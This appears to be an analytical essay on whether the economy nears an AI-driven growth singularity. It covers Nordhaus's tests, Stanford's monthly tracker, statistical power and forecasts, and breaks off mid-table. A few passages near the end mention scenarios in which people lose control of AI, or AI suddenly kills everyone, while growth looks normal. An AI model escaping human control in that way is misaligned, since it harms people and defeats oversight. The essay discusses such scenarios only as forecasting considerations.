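In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus, whose 1972 paper had identified the productivity slowdown early, looked for signs of an acceleration. He built a model in which cheap computing makes growth explode, worked out which statistics should change as that happens, and looked for those changes in American data. He defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year, compared with Davidson's 30%. Two of his six tests were weakly positive, but extending their trends still put the singularity about a century away. Since June 2026, a group at Stanford has run a revised version of the tests every month. The latest results show some movement in half of the indicators but none in output or productivity growth.

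### How cheap computing could make growth explode

Computing has been getting cheaper for decades without making the economy grow any faster. Nordhaus estimated that the cost of a standard calculation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. But making most things also takes workers, energy and materials, so the effect of cheaper computing on growth depends on how easily computers can replace those other inputs.

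Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how much firms switch between computing and labour when their relative price changes. Suppose computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 12.5% more computing relative to labour, so computing's share of their spending on the two rises. If the elasticity is 0.7, they use only about 7% more, and the share falls. At exactly one, the share stays the same.

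Nordhaus's model has two inputs. One is information capital, such as computers and software, and the other is labour, which stands for everything else:

output = F(A × K, L),

where K is the amount of information capital, A is its quality and L is labour. Quality improves at a constant rate, labour doesn't improve at all, and the economy invests a fixed share of its output in new capital. Growth is then

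growth of output = a × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − a) × growth of L,

where a is the capital share. CBO's growth model has a similar form, but here all technical progress comes through capital, and the capital share can change.

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is exactly one, the capital share stays constant and growth settles at a steady rate. With a capital share of 0.3, a constant workforce and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth is 4.3% a year. If the elasticity is below one, labour becomes a bottleneck. Its share of income rises towards 100%, and output per person eventually stops growing, however good computers become.

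If the elasticity is above one, the capital share rises towards 100%. Output is then roughly proportional to A × K and hardly depends on the number of workers. Each machine produces 10% more every year, and a fixed share of output goes into building more machines. If the capital stock grows by 20% one year, it grows by 22% the next and about 24% the year after. The growth rate therefore rises without limit, even though technology never improves by more than 10% a year.

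Nordhaus simulated this case with a constant workforce, capital improving by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of his chart. Wage growth also accelerated, reaching 200% a year by year 80, although workers by then received only a tiny share of total income.

The explosion takes so long because the capital share must first rise a long way. In the simulation, output growth passes 20% a year at about the same time as the capital share passes 80%. In a model of this kind, the ratio of capital's income to labour's grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the growth of A × K per worker, where σ is the elasticity. With σ at 1.25, that factor is 0.2, so if A × K per worker grows by 15% a year, the ratio grows by 3% a year, and the capital share takes about 75 years to rise from 30% to 80%. With an elasticity of 2, the same rise would take about 30 years.

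Consumers could also speed up growth by spending more of their income on products that are quickly getting cheaper. This could never raise growth above the rate of the fastest industry, so it can't cause a singularity. Nordhaus tested for this shift using 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. The products whose prices fell fastest had slightly declined as a share of spending, which slowed growth in total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

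The model assumes that technology improves at a constant 10% a year, so it leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research. Nordhaus discussed models in which research speeds up further research, but noted that economists had not taken their prediction of unlimited growth seriously, partly because productivity growth had not accelerated.

### Nordhaus's six tests

The table gives the results from the 2017 draft of the paper.

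| What the model predicts | Data up to | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | 2014 | Close to one, and either side of it depending on the method | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | 2014 | TFP growth of 1.0% a year from 2000, well below its 1950s peak | Negative |
| Rising capital share | 2015 | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, singularity in about 100 years |
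| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | 2012 | Down 0.2% a year from 2000 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | 2012 | Slow rise, mostly in software and research | Positive, singularity in more than 100 years |
| Faster TFP growth outside the technology industries | 2014 | No general acceleration | Negative |

The elasticity matters most, because it must be above one for growth to explode in the model. Earlier studies had put it anywhere from 0.7, in American manufacturing, to about 1.25. For American business from 1948 to 2014, Nordhaus estimated it at about 1.1 if technology improved capital and labour equally, and between 0.66 and 0.75 if technology persistently favoured one of them. His model assumes that technology improves only capital, so the lower estimates, which imply that growth would not explode, seem more relevant to it. But some of them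 were not statistically distinguishable from one.

Nordhaus looked at information capital separately and found elasticities above one for most of the period since 1929. For computers, though, the elasticity fell from 1.33 in 1965–89 to 0.60 in 2000–15, which means computers lost share in the capital stock even as they kept getting cheaper.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias about the paper's 2015 draft, put the best estimates of the elasticity below one. Four of the draft's six other predictions had also failed. The post treated this as a clear rejection of the model, but added that many other economic models of a singularity are possible.

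An elasticity estimated from past data also reflects only the machines in use at the time. For information capital to take over the economy, AI would have to do everything people do, including examining patients and reading bedtime stories to children. In Nordhaus's example, an airline that cuts its crews from two pilots to one doubles its output per pilot, but if it can cut the last pilot too, labour no longer limits how many planes it can fly. Estimates from an economy that still needs some labour can't show how an economy that needs none would behave.

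Nordhaus dated the singularity by extending the two positive trends, a method he admitted was primitive. He extended the recent rise in the capital share in a straight line, and it reached 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. He did much the same for information capital. Information-processing equipment and intellectual property, which includes software and research, rose from 4.6% of private capital in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012. At that growth rate, they would take nearly another 140 years to reach 80%.

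Nordhaus also considered whether the official statistics were missing a boom, as Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had argued. If statisticians understate how fast computers are improving, they will also understate the inputs of an airline that uses computers. The airline will then seem to produce more from less, and its measured TFP growth will rise. Comparing 2000–2014 with 1987–2000, Nordhaus found that TFP growth had risen in some industries, including air transport (from 2.1% to 3.2% a year), but had fallen in many others.

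This check can't detect errors in measuring products that consumers buy directly, such as phones. Nordhaus put consumers' purchases of information technology at about 2.5% of GDP. He calculated that understating their productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year would lower the national figure by 0.025 points. The correct answer is 0.25 points, which would be a noticeable part of the recent productivity slowdown but far too small to hide growth of 20% a year.

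### How old the data were

Nordhaus published the paper in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. He used the same six tests and reached the same verdict, but now called it tentative and said the tests could give early warning of a singularity. The introduction refers to the strong American economy of 2019.

Much of the data behind the published paper was several years old when it came out in 2021. The paper's archive, *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021), contains a capital-stock file that Nordhaus last changed in June 2014, so the tests that use the capital stock probably still ended in 2012 or 2013. The newest data file, on total factor productivity, is from September 2019. The paper therefore describes the economy before ChatGPT and the investment boom that followed.

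### Stanford's monthly tracker

Nordhaus had hoped to keep a running scoreboard of his tests. Erik Brynjolfsson, who made the productivity bet with Gordon, now runs one with Connacher Murphy and Phil Trammell at Stanford. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched its AI Economic Indicators, which include the scoreboard, on 10 June 2026. The group first called it the Takeoff Tracker but soon renamed it the Transformation Tracker. The group is looking for a change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster.

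The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: rising productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital. The lab dropped the elasticity of substitution because up-to-date, consistent estimates are hard to maintain. For a similar reason, it left out productivity gains that official statistics miss, but it plans to add a measure of them.

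It dropped the ratio of capital to output because it was unclear which way the ratio should move. Early on, companies might build a lot of equipment before it raised output much, so the ratio would rise. Later, each unit of capital would produce more and more, and the ratio would fall.

Nordhaus's equations support this decision. Once output is proportional to A × K, quality-adjusted capital stops rising relative to output, and the number of machines per unit of output falls by about 9% a year. Nordhaus had counted a fall in this ratio as evidence against a singularity, but in his model it could fall because a singularity was close.

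The group also added output growth, labour productivity, real interest rates and energy use. It expects rapid growth to need a lot of energy even if computers become much more efficient. Nordhaus was less sure, because the energy needed per calculation had fallen about ten-trillion-fold since the first electronic computers.

Another addition is the network-adjusted capital share, which is the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital along its whole supply chain. Part of the price of a phone, for example, pays the assembler's workers, part goes to the assembler's owners, and the rest pays suppliers, who divide their income in the same way. If this share reached 100% for electronics, machines would be making more machines without any human labour.

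### How the tracker rates an indicator

The group fits a straight-line trend to each series up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how far and for how long the series tends to deviate from it. For shares, it uses the logarithm of s/(1 − s), where s is the share, which keeps simulated shares between 0 and 100%. It then simulates many paths the series might have taken after 2019 by chance, re-estimating the trend for each simulation because the original estimate is uncertain.

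Finally, it compares the one-year average of the actual data with the same average in the simulations. A result in the top 5% counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one in the next 15% as mild evidence. A result in the bottom 20% counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

The simulated paths vary around the level that the trend line had reached in 2010, rather than continuing the old trend. The group chose this so that keeping up an earlier rise counts in an indicator's favor, while an indicator that had been falling has to recover first. As a result, an indicator can show strong evidence without any change in its trend.

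Suppose a share rises by 0.2 percentage points a year both before and after 2019, with chance deviations that are typically 1.5 points. By 2026 it would be, on average, 3.2 points above its 2010 level, while the threshold for strong evidence would be about 2.5 points above that level. The share would therefore get a strong rating about 70% of the time, even though its trend had not changed.

### The reading of 1 July 2026

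The latest reading gave two indicators a strong rating, four a mild one and six a neutral one. None was contradictory.

| Indicator | Rating | Recent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share | Strong | Continues its long rise |
| Software and R&D as a share of business capital | Strong | Continues its long rise |
| Computing and communications equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back at its level of the early 2000s |
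| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Real interest rate, ten years | Mild | High, but within its historical range |
| Electricity generation growth | Mild | Slightly above average |
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its average |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
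| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any industry | Neutral | Flat, below an earlier peak |
| Energy consumption growth | Neutral | Around its average |

A research note by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) counted two strong, three mild and seven neutral ratings for May. In the later reading, only the real interest rate changed, from neutral to mild. The group saw no decisive evidence of a transformation in either reading, and Trammell wrote on the June version of the lab's page that the economic data still showed little sign of rapid automation.

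Both strong ratings are for series that, like the hypothetical share above, were already rising before 2019. They show that two long trends have continued, as Nordhaus's model requires, but neither is a structural break.

### False alarms among twelve indicators

With twelve indicators, one or two may look unusual by luck. If all twelve were independent and each had a 5% chance of a strong rating when nothing was happening, the chance of at least one strong rating would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The chance of two or more would be about 12%. Each indicator would also have a 20% chance of being rated mild or above, so on average 2.4 would be. Six or more would be rated that high only about 2% of the time, so the July reading looks fairly significant.

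These figures don't apply to the tracker as Stanford has built it, mainly because of the 2010 baseline. If even one of the twelve indicators behaves like the hypothetical share, the chance of at least one strong rating is 70% or more. An indicator with a falling trend has well below a 5% chance of a strong rating.

Many of the indicators also overlap. Both measures of productivity growth depend on output growth, electricity generation is related to total energy use, and software appears in two of the shares. If the twelve behaved like four independent indicators, the chance of at least one false strong rating would fall from 46% to 19%. But the average number of false ratings would stay the same, so false ratings would come in clusters. Six ratings of mild or above are therefore weaker evidence than the 2% figure suggests.

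The short history is another problem, because statistical models fitted to only 23 years of data tend to underestimate how long an unusual spell can last. This makes the simulated range too narrow, so ordinary swings fall outside it too often. Re-estimating the trend in each simulation accounts for some of the uncertainty but probably doesn't remove this bias.

Monthly updates raise the chance of a false alarm, but by less than the same number of independent ratings would, because each rating uses a full year of data and shares most of it with the previous one. With twelve independent indicators and one fresh reading of each per year, the chance of at least one false strong rating over five years would be about 95%.

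The true false-alarm rate is hard to calculate, but the chance of getting at least one strong rating by false alarm is probably well above 46%, because at least two of the indicators had been rising for years. The baseline problem affects the growth-rate indicators less, since American growth had no comparable upward trend.

Computing and communications equipment last made up this large a share of business equipment in the early 2000s, after the technology boom. Anyone who took that as a sign of explosive growth would have been wrong, because productivity growth slowed a few years later.

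### Other reasons for a rising capital share

The capital share gave a positive result in Nordhaus's tests and a strong one in Stanford's tracker, but it can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Nordhaus counted all income other than employees' pay as capital income, including depreciation, mineral royalties and the earnings of the self-employed, which are partly pay for their own work. Some economists attribute much of the measured rise to such measurement problems or to housing. Nordhaus treated his figures as an upper limit.

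Housing probably explains only part of the rise in capital's share of income. Nordhaus estimates that the share rose by about 0.45 percentage points a year after 2000 in the whole economy, and by about 0.3 points a year in the nonfarm business sector, which excludes owner-occupied homes.

Weaker competition would also raise the capital share. Suppose a bakery earns 100 after paying for ingredients and pays its bakers 60. If its only local rival closes, it might raise its prices and earn 110 from the same bread. The capital share then rises from 40% to about 45%, although the bakery hasn't bought any new ovens. Nordhaus's model uses the capital share to measure how much capital contributes to production, but he noted that the two are equal only under perfect competition. Moving labour-intensive work abroad can also raise the capital share, because the wages for that work no longer count in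 national income.

The second strong indicator, the combined share of software and research and development (R&D), is also ambiguous because a boom in pharmaceuticals could raise it. R&D includes work such as drug trials, and in 2012 its stock in Nordhaus's data was more than twice that of software.

In Nordhaus's simulation, wages grow faster and faster as the capital share rises. But real wages in private business grew by 2.3% a year from 1960 to 1990, 2.6% in the 1990s and 1.5% from 2000 to 2013, when the capital share was rising most clearly. This slowdown fits weaker competition or offshoring better than an approaching singularity.

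Stanford's July reading shows a similar mismatch. The capital share is high, but productivity growth hasn't changed, and capital's share of the price of electronics is flat or falling slightly. If automation explained the high national capital share, we would expect electronics to be one of the first places where capital's share rose.

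## Could these tests rule out a sharp acceleration late in the 2020s?

Nordhaus's tests and Stanford's tracker both found productivity growing at an ordinary rate. How much this counts against a coming acceleration depends on the tests' power, or the chance that a test reports a break when there is one. Before a break starts, growth figures look the same whether or not one is coming, so any test's power to detect a coming break equals its false-alarm rate. A negative result in 2026 therefore can't rule out a sudden acceleration in 2029. It does count against accelerations that should have begun by now, though only weakly against small ones.

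### How many years a test needs

A calculation illustrates the problem. Suppose that annual growth in output per hour typically differs from its trend by 1.5 percentage points, which is realistic for the United States. *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) reports a standard deviation of 1.6 points for the first published annual figures and 1.5 for the latest ones. Suppose also that the deviations are independent and normally distributed, and that an economist knows both the old trend and the year in which a break would have started.

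The average of n years of growth then has a standard error of 1.5/√n. A one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate reports a break when that average is at least 1.64 standard errors above the old trend. To have 80% power, the test needs a true shift of about 2.49 standard errors, which gives

years of data needed = 6.2 × (1.5 / shift)².

A one-point rise in growth takes about 14 years to detect with 80% power, and a three-point rise takes about a year and a half. An eight-point jump would show up in the first annual figure.

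| Years since the break | Power, 1-point rise | 1.5-point rise | 3-point rise | 8-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet started | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 16% | 26% | 64% | over 99% |
| 3 | 31% | 53% | 97% | over 99% |
| 5 | 44% | 72% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10 | 68% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

These figures are too optimistic because nobody knows the old trend exactly. If the economist estimates it from the previous twenty years, the estimation error adds to the uncertainty, and detecting a one-point rise takes about 46 years instead of 14. Detecting a three-point rise takes about as long as before.

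The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker is even less suited to detecting a small, lasting change. It rates only the latest one-year average of each indicator, so evidence doesn't build up from year to year. If the noise is 1.5 points and we ignore the tracker's uncertainty about the trend, a one-point rise in productivity growth would have about a 16% chance of a strong rating and a 43% chance of at least a mild one. Those chances would be the same in the tenth year of the rise as in the first. An eight-point jump would almost certainly get a strong rating within a year.

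### When nobody knows the date

An economist who doesn't know when a break began can test every possible year and pick the one with the strongest evidence, but testing so many years makes it more likely that one will look like a break by chance. In *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (1993), the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how much stricter the test must be to allow for this. He explains that the usual statistical tables don't apply because a break date exists only if there was a break. With the usual settings, a shift in the average has to be about three standard errors from zero to count as significant, compared with about two in an ordinary two-sided test with a known date.

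Economists also normally don't look for breaks close to either end of the data, often excluding the first and last 15%. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* describes this as the conventional approach. American data on output per hour begin in 1947, so a test on data through 2026 would cover no break later than about 2014. If growth jumped by eight percentage points in 2026, average growth since 2014 would rise by only two-thirds of a point, less than one and a half standard errors. The test would not detect the jump, even though growth that year would be more than five standard deviations above trend.

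Other tests deal with this case directly. Andrews (2002), in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, developed a test for a change that affects only the last few observations, or even just one. An older test by Gregory Chow could do this only under restrictive assumptions, including normally distributed errors. Andrews instead judges how unusual the latest observations are by comparing them with the earlier data. In the simplest case, with about eighty years of data, a 5% test finds a break if no more than about four earlier figures exceeded their expected values by as much as the newest one does.

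An end-of-sample test would quickly detect an eight-point jump, but it can't make up for missing years of data after the break. A longer history before the break gives a better estimate of normal growth but no information about growth afterward. McCracken (2012), in *Consistent Testing for Structural Change at the Ends of the Sample*, found in simulations that a test's power to detect a break falls as the break moves closer to the end of the data. A standard test that divides the data at a fixed proportion becomes certain to detect a break as the series lengthens only if the number of years after the break grows faster than the square root of the total number of years.

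### Early figures and later revisions

The most recent years matter most for detecting a new break, but statisticians have so far revised them least. Glaser, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?*, studied quarterly figures for 2000–2015. Over five years, statisticians revised the annualised growth rate for a typical quarter up or down by 1.64 percentage points.

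Many of these errors cancel out over a year or more, but the first estimates were still too high by 0.32 points on average. If the latest five years of data had the same bias, a test on those years would give a false alarm about 12% of the time instead of 5%. First estimates that are too low, like those of 1996, can hide a real acceleration. Both kinds of error matter when testing for a one-point change in growth, but they hardly matter for an eight-point change.

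Productivity is harder to measure than output or employment. Jacobs and van Norden (2016), in *Why are initial estimates of productivity growth so unreliable?*, point out that it usually varies less than output, because firms use more labour and capital when they produce more. An error of a given size is therefore larger relative to the actual changes in productivity. Glaser and colleagues found that revisions to output and hours tend to go in the same direction, but the correlation is weak, so their effects on measured productivity only partly offset each other.

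Even perfect statistics for a given year would leave most of the uncertainty about that year's trend growth. Goto and colleagues estimated how this uncertainty, measured by the variance of the error, falls as information arrives. The first official figure for the year removes about a fifth of it, and later revisions bring the total to about a third. Twelve more years of data bring it to about three-quarters, so economists learn more about a year's trend from later growth than from better measurement of the year itself.

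### What a negative result does to a probability

Bayes' rule turns these figures into a change of belief. If someone gives a break a probability p beforehand, then after a negative result the probability is

p × (1 − power) / [p × (1 − power) + (1 − p) × (1 − false-alarm rate)].

The table applies this to several possible breaks. Each row compares one break with no break, giving the break a starting probability of 20%.

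| Possible break | Chance of a negative result if it is real | Probability after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden break in 2029 | 95% | 20% |
| One-point rise that began three years ago | 69% | 15% |
| Three-point rise that began a year ago | 36% | 9% |
| Three-point rise that began three years ago | 3% | under 1% |
| Eight-point jump a year ago | under 0.1% | close to 0% |

A negative result doesn't lower the probability of a break in 2029, because such a result is equally likely whether growth breaks that year or not at all. It can even raise that probability slightly by making an earlier break less likely. Someone who gives a 20% chance to a sudden break in 2029, 20% to a one-point rise that began three years ago and 60% to no break would put the sudden break at about 21% after a negative result.

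Ordinary growth does count against a forecast that the jump would have happened by now. Suppose a forecaster gives an eight-point jump a 5% chance in each year from 2026 to 2029. If growth in 2026 is normal, the chance of a jump in the three remaining years is about 16%, down from 20% for all four. The chance falls only because 2026 has been ruled out, which is not evidence about the later years.

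In one prominent scenario, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence (2026)* turns this into a path for world GDP that stays on its historical trend of about 2% a year until the end of 2026. Growth figures for 2026 therefore could not distinguish that path from one without an acceleration.

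### How much warning growth models promise

A negative result would be more informative if, in theory, a long build-up always had to come before a sharp acceleration. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth took about 70 years to become explosive, but that length depends on his assumptions about how easily capital replaces labour and how fast capital improves and accumulates.

In the model, the ratio of capital income to labour income grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the growth rate of effective capital per worker. Effective capital is the amount of capital multiplied by its quality, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The table shows how long capital's share of income takes to rise from 30% to 80%, the level at which growth passes 20% a year in Nordhaus's simulation. Growth is in log points, so 0.15 is about 16% a year and 0.74 is slightly more than doubling every year.

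| Elasticity of substitution | Effective capital grows by 0.15 a year | Effective capital grows by 0.74 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 75 years | 15 years |
| 5 | 19 years | 4 years |

An elasticity of 5 is far above any of Nordhaus's estimates for capital and labour in the past. It would mean that AI could easily take over most work, which is what is in dispute. The faster growth rate is also extreme for the whole capital stock, though AI computing power has grown faster. A stock of chips that doubles every nine months grows by 0.92 log points a year.

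In the fastest case, the capital share would give no useful warning. Output growth is roughly the capital share times the growth of effective capital. With a share of 30% and effective capital growing by 0.74 log points a year, output would grow by about 25% a year from the start, before the share had moved.

The tests would give some warning if only information capital grew this fast and it began as a small part of the economy. If it earned 3% of national income and the elasticity were 5, it would add about 2 percentage points to growth at first, 4 after a year, 7 after two years, 11 after three and 18 after four. If the old trend already included the first 2 points, a test would probably detect a break once the second year's figures were available, about two years before growth reached 20%. With an elasticity of 1.25, the same increase would take about 17 years.

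Slow movement in the capital share is therefore good evidence against a nearly complete growth explosion on Nordhaus's slow path, but it does little to rule out a faster one that hasn't started.

The acceleration has a different cause in some other models. Nordhaus assumes that capital improves at a fixed rate, but in *Data-Driven Automation (2026)* it improves as the economy grows and produces more data. Data and capital then reinforce each other, and output becomes infinite in finite time even if each extra piece of data is much less useful than the last. This can happen even if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, which would prevent the explosion in Nordhaus's model.

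*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes Robin Hanson's 2001 model of machine intelligence, which has a rapid transition to faster growth. At first, machines are so expensive that they do only the tasks where they have the greatest advantage over people, and output grows at a familiar 4.3% a year. Once machines are cheap enough to do most jobs, growth rises towards the rate at which computing improves, about 40% a year. A test of growth before the transition would find nothing unusual.

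There may be a physical limit on how sudden a change can be. AI systems that help to design their successors could improve faster and faster, but each round of design, training and testing takes time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that capability can't head towards infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Ord expects faster-than-exponential progress to end once developers can't shorten the rounds any further. This only weakly limits how suddenly annual growth statistics could change, though, because developers could complete twelve three-month rounds in three years.

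### Why a gradual rise would make the tests count

Many people who think AI could produce explosive growth still expect growth to rise noticeably beforehand. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues for a "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, which a test would detect immediately, giving several years' warning of a one-year doubling. A slow takeoff doesn't by itself guarantee any warning of 19% growth, but the same reasoning suggests that growth would reach 5% and 10% first.

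History supports this view. Industrialization was the largest acceleration on record, and it took decades to show clearly in British output per person. Computers, electricity and modern chemicals each changed how people worked without producing a jump in the growth rate. An economy needs power stations, factories and trained staff before it can use a new technology everywhere, and it can't get all of these in a year.

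If growth can only accelerate gradually, ordinary growth today implies a later date for explosive growth. Suppose someone gives explosive growth in 2029 a probability of 20%, and is certain that growth would have been three percentage points higher for the previous three years if it were coming. A test that finds no such rise then cuts the probability to under 1%. If they think there is an 80% chance that such a rise would come first, the probability falls to about 5%, and if they think the chance is 50%, it falls to about 11%. If they are certain that no such rise would come first, it stays at 20%. Two people can therefore accept the same test result and power calculation but disagree about 2029, because they disagree about how likely an earlier rise would be.

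A commenter in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper, made a version of this case. The commenter counted slow productivity growth and the slow rise in the capital share as evidence against a singularity soon, and also argued that periods of acceleration and stagnation tend to persist, which Roodman's model of world output leaves out. After about forty years of relative stagnation, the commenter expected more of it, and thought this should delay the model's explosion by at least 20 to 40 years. Added to Roodman's median date of 2047, that delay gives 2067 to 2087 at the earliest.

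The commenter put the chance of a singularity by 2100 at probably under 50% on economic arguments alone, but still saw a meaningful chance of one soon. The commenter also doubted that Nordhaus's method was more trustworthy than Roodman's, because Nordhaus's used a fairly small amount of short-term data and made stronger assumptions about how technology would change the economy. Both criticisms seem right. The persistence argument also extrapolates from a few long periods when no machine could do most human work.

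### Why output might move late

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has argued that GDP is a poor guide to AI progress. New capabilities have to come before the growth they cause, and the delay could be long. The first systems with an important ability may be too expensive to replace many workers. Firms then have to design products, build factories and compete with established companies. Governments might also keep the best systems for themselves. Kokotajlo mainly worries that people could lose control of AI during that delay, while growth still looked normal.

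*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes a starker view from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, who expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. If he is right, no economic test will ever give a warning. His scenario and Kokotajlo's loss of control are both reasons not to treat normal growth as a sign of safety, but neither is a forecast of explosive growth.

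Kokotajlo's argument implies that today's output figures understate what AI can do. But if output lags because factories take years to build, the acceleration to explosive growth will probably be gradual, giving the tests time to detect it. The tests would miss a late acceleration only if it were also sudden.

Bottlenecks could make an acceleration start suddenly. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy describes a model in which inventing new technologies requires many different tasks, all of them essential. If machines take over half the tasks and the displaced workers help with the rest, progress is twice as fast. But ideas also get harder to find. If each year machines take over 1% of tasks and every task takes 1% more work, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%. Clancy thinks this is roughly what happened in the twentieth century.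 He put the chance of explosive growth at 10% to 20%, even with AI that could do most or all human work.

In the same model, growth could rise late and fast. If AI took over another tenth of all tasks each year, starting when growth was 2%, and ideas did not become harder to find, growth would be 4% after five years, when half the tasks were automated, 10% after eight years and 20% after nine. A test that used the date automation began would have little chance of detecting the acceleration in the first three years, but would reach 80% power in the sixth or seventh year, two or three years before growth reached 20%.

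Tamay Besiroglu, who argued the other side and put the chance at 65%, thought bottlenecks were more likely to delay explosive growth than to prevent it. He argued that gains in the automated tasks have little effect on output while people still have to do the rest, but when AI can do the last few tasks, the economy gets much of the accumulated benefit at once. Clancy replied that machines have been taking over work for more than a century, and firms have always had an incentive to automate whatever was holding them back, yet growth didn't accelerate. Besiroglu answered that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required costly changes elsewhere, whereas AI could take over many tasks at once.

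Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, people's preference for human-made goods and services, and shortages of inputs that firms can't increase quickly, such as land and energy. They concluded that none was decisive, partly because many don't specify how much a bottleneck would limit growth, such as whether an energy shortage would hold it to 5% or 50%. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warned against confidence in that figure.

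Growth would be steady for now whether the economy's bottleneck is permanent or temporary. We therefore can't tell from today's growth figures which kind it is, and a negative test is compatible with either.

### Indicators that could move sooner

The Stanford group chose direct measures of economic impact over more speculative leading indicators, so a positive result would be more convincing but would come later. When the group launched its indicators in June, Brynjolfsson said that people shouldn't rely on "anecdotes or lagging indicators", according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Output and productivity growth are lagging indicators of AI's effects. Real interest rates, which the tracker includes, could rise earlier because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, but they also rise when governments borrow more.

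The share of tasks that AI performs is probably a better early sign, because it has to rise before automation can affect output. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model an economy where AI also speeds up research. In their model, automating 8% of tasks in every sector would double long-run growth, and automating 13% would make growth explosive. Automating tasks in computer-hardware research matters about ten times as much in the model as automating tasks in the production of ordinary goods and services.

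If their model is right, the growth rate gives little warning. A test would need about three and a half years to detect a doubling of growth from 2% to 4% with 80% power, and by then automation might have risen from 8% to 13%. Surveys of what firms use AI for could show the change sooner. Fortune (2026) reported that Brynjolfsson had found a small group of heavy users whose AI agents complete whole sequences of work in hours instead of weeks, while many businesses still used AI very little. Growth in the size of that group would be informative well before it affected national productivity.

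However, the 13% threshold shouldn't be taken literally, because the model assumes that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work, which rules out severe bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, though they found that automating new tasks fast enough could overcome them. The timing is also very uncertain. Growth might take many decades to explode if automation is just above the threshold. But in one rough calculation, which also leaves out bottlenecks, fully automating software research and automating a little elsewhere produces a singularity within six years.

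Another early sign would be a change in how fast AI itself improves. Ord starts from a standard equation,

rate of improvement = k × Aʳ,

where A is a measure of AI's capability or efficiency and k is a constant. If r is one, A grows exponentially. If r is above one, each improvement makes the next one proportionally faster, and A reaches infinity after 1 / ((r − 1) × g) years, where g is its current growth rate in log points. The computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, according to research that Davidson and colleagues cite, which makes g about 1.1. With an r of 1.05, the equation gives 18 years. With 1.2 it gives four and a half, and with 1.5 less than two. These dates would apply only if AI did all the research, and Ord expects something to interrupt the process before it reaches infinity.

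*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity (2025)* proposes monitoring this by estimating r from recent data, using a moving window, and testing whether it is above one. In principle, this could detect an acceleration years before it appeared in GDP, but the estimate would have to be very precise, since a difference of 0.15 in r separates 18 years from less than five. Even an r above one isn't conclusive. Ord gives the example of improvement at a rate of A × log A, which is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. The measured r would then be slightly above one at every point, and the test could wrongly indicate an approaching singularity.

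By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, it is more useful to measure how much of a worker's job AI can do than to track hardware prices. In one of their models, growth exceeds 30% a year if the computing equipment for an AI that does an average worker's job costs less than about $15,000, assuming that the economy saves 20% of its income. They estimated in 2023 that hardware able to match the human brain already cost about that much, which would mean that hardware prices were no longer the main obstacle.

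All these indicators detect progress in AI better than GDP does, but they are less closely tied to growth. Suppose, using made-up figures, that an indicator has an 80% chance of turning positive three years before a growth explosion and a 30% chance of doing so when no explosion is coming. A negative reading would lower a 20% probability of an explosion to about 7%, and a positive one would raise it to 40%. A test on growth would leave it at 20% if the break hadn't started. Nobody can measure the indicator's true chances, because no economy has yet had an AI-driven explosion. The nearest precedent is discouraging, since decades of ever cheaper computing did not make American growth take off.

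## What do official forecasts now assume about AI, and how much should their record count?

Official forecasters have begun to include AI in their projections, but only as a small addition to the trend. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) adds 0.1 percentage points a year to its forecast of American productivity growth, and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) adds 0.2 points to its forecast for Britain. The White House is far more optimistic, but the 3% growth it forecasts would only match the American average from 1953 to 2019.

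### Forecasts made in 2026

| Forecaster | Published | Output growth, % a year | AI's contribution to productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
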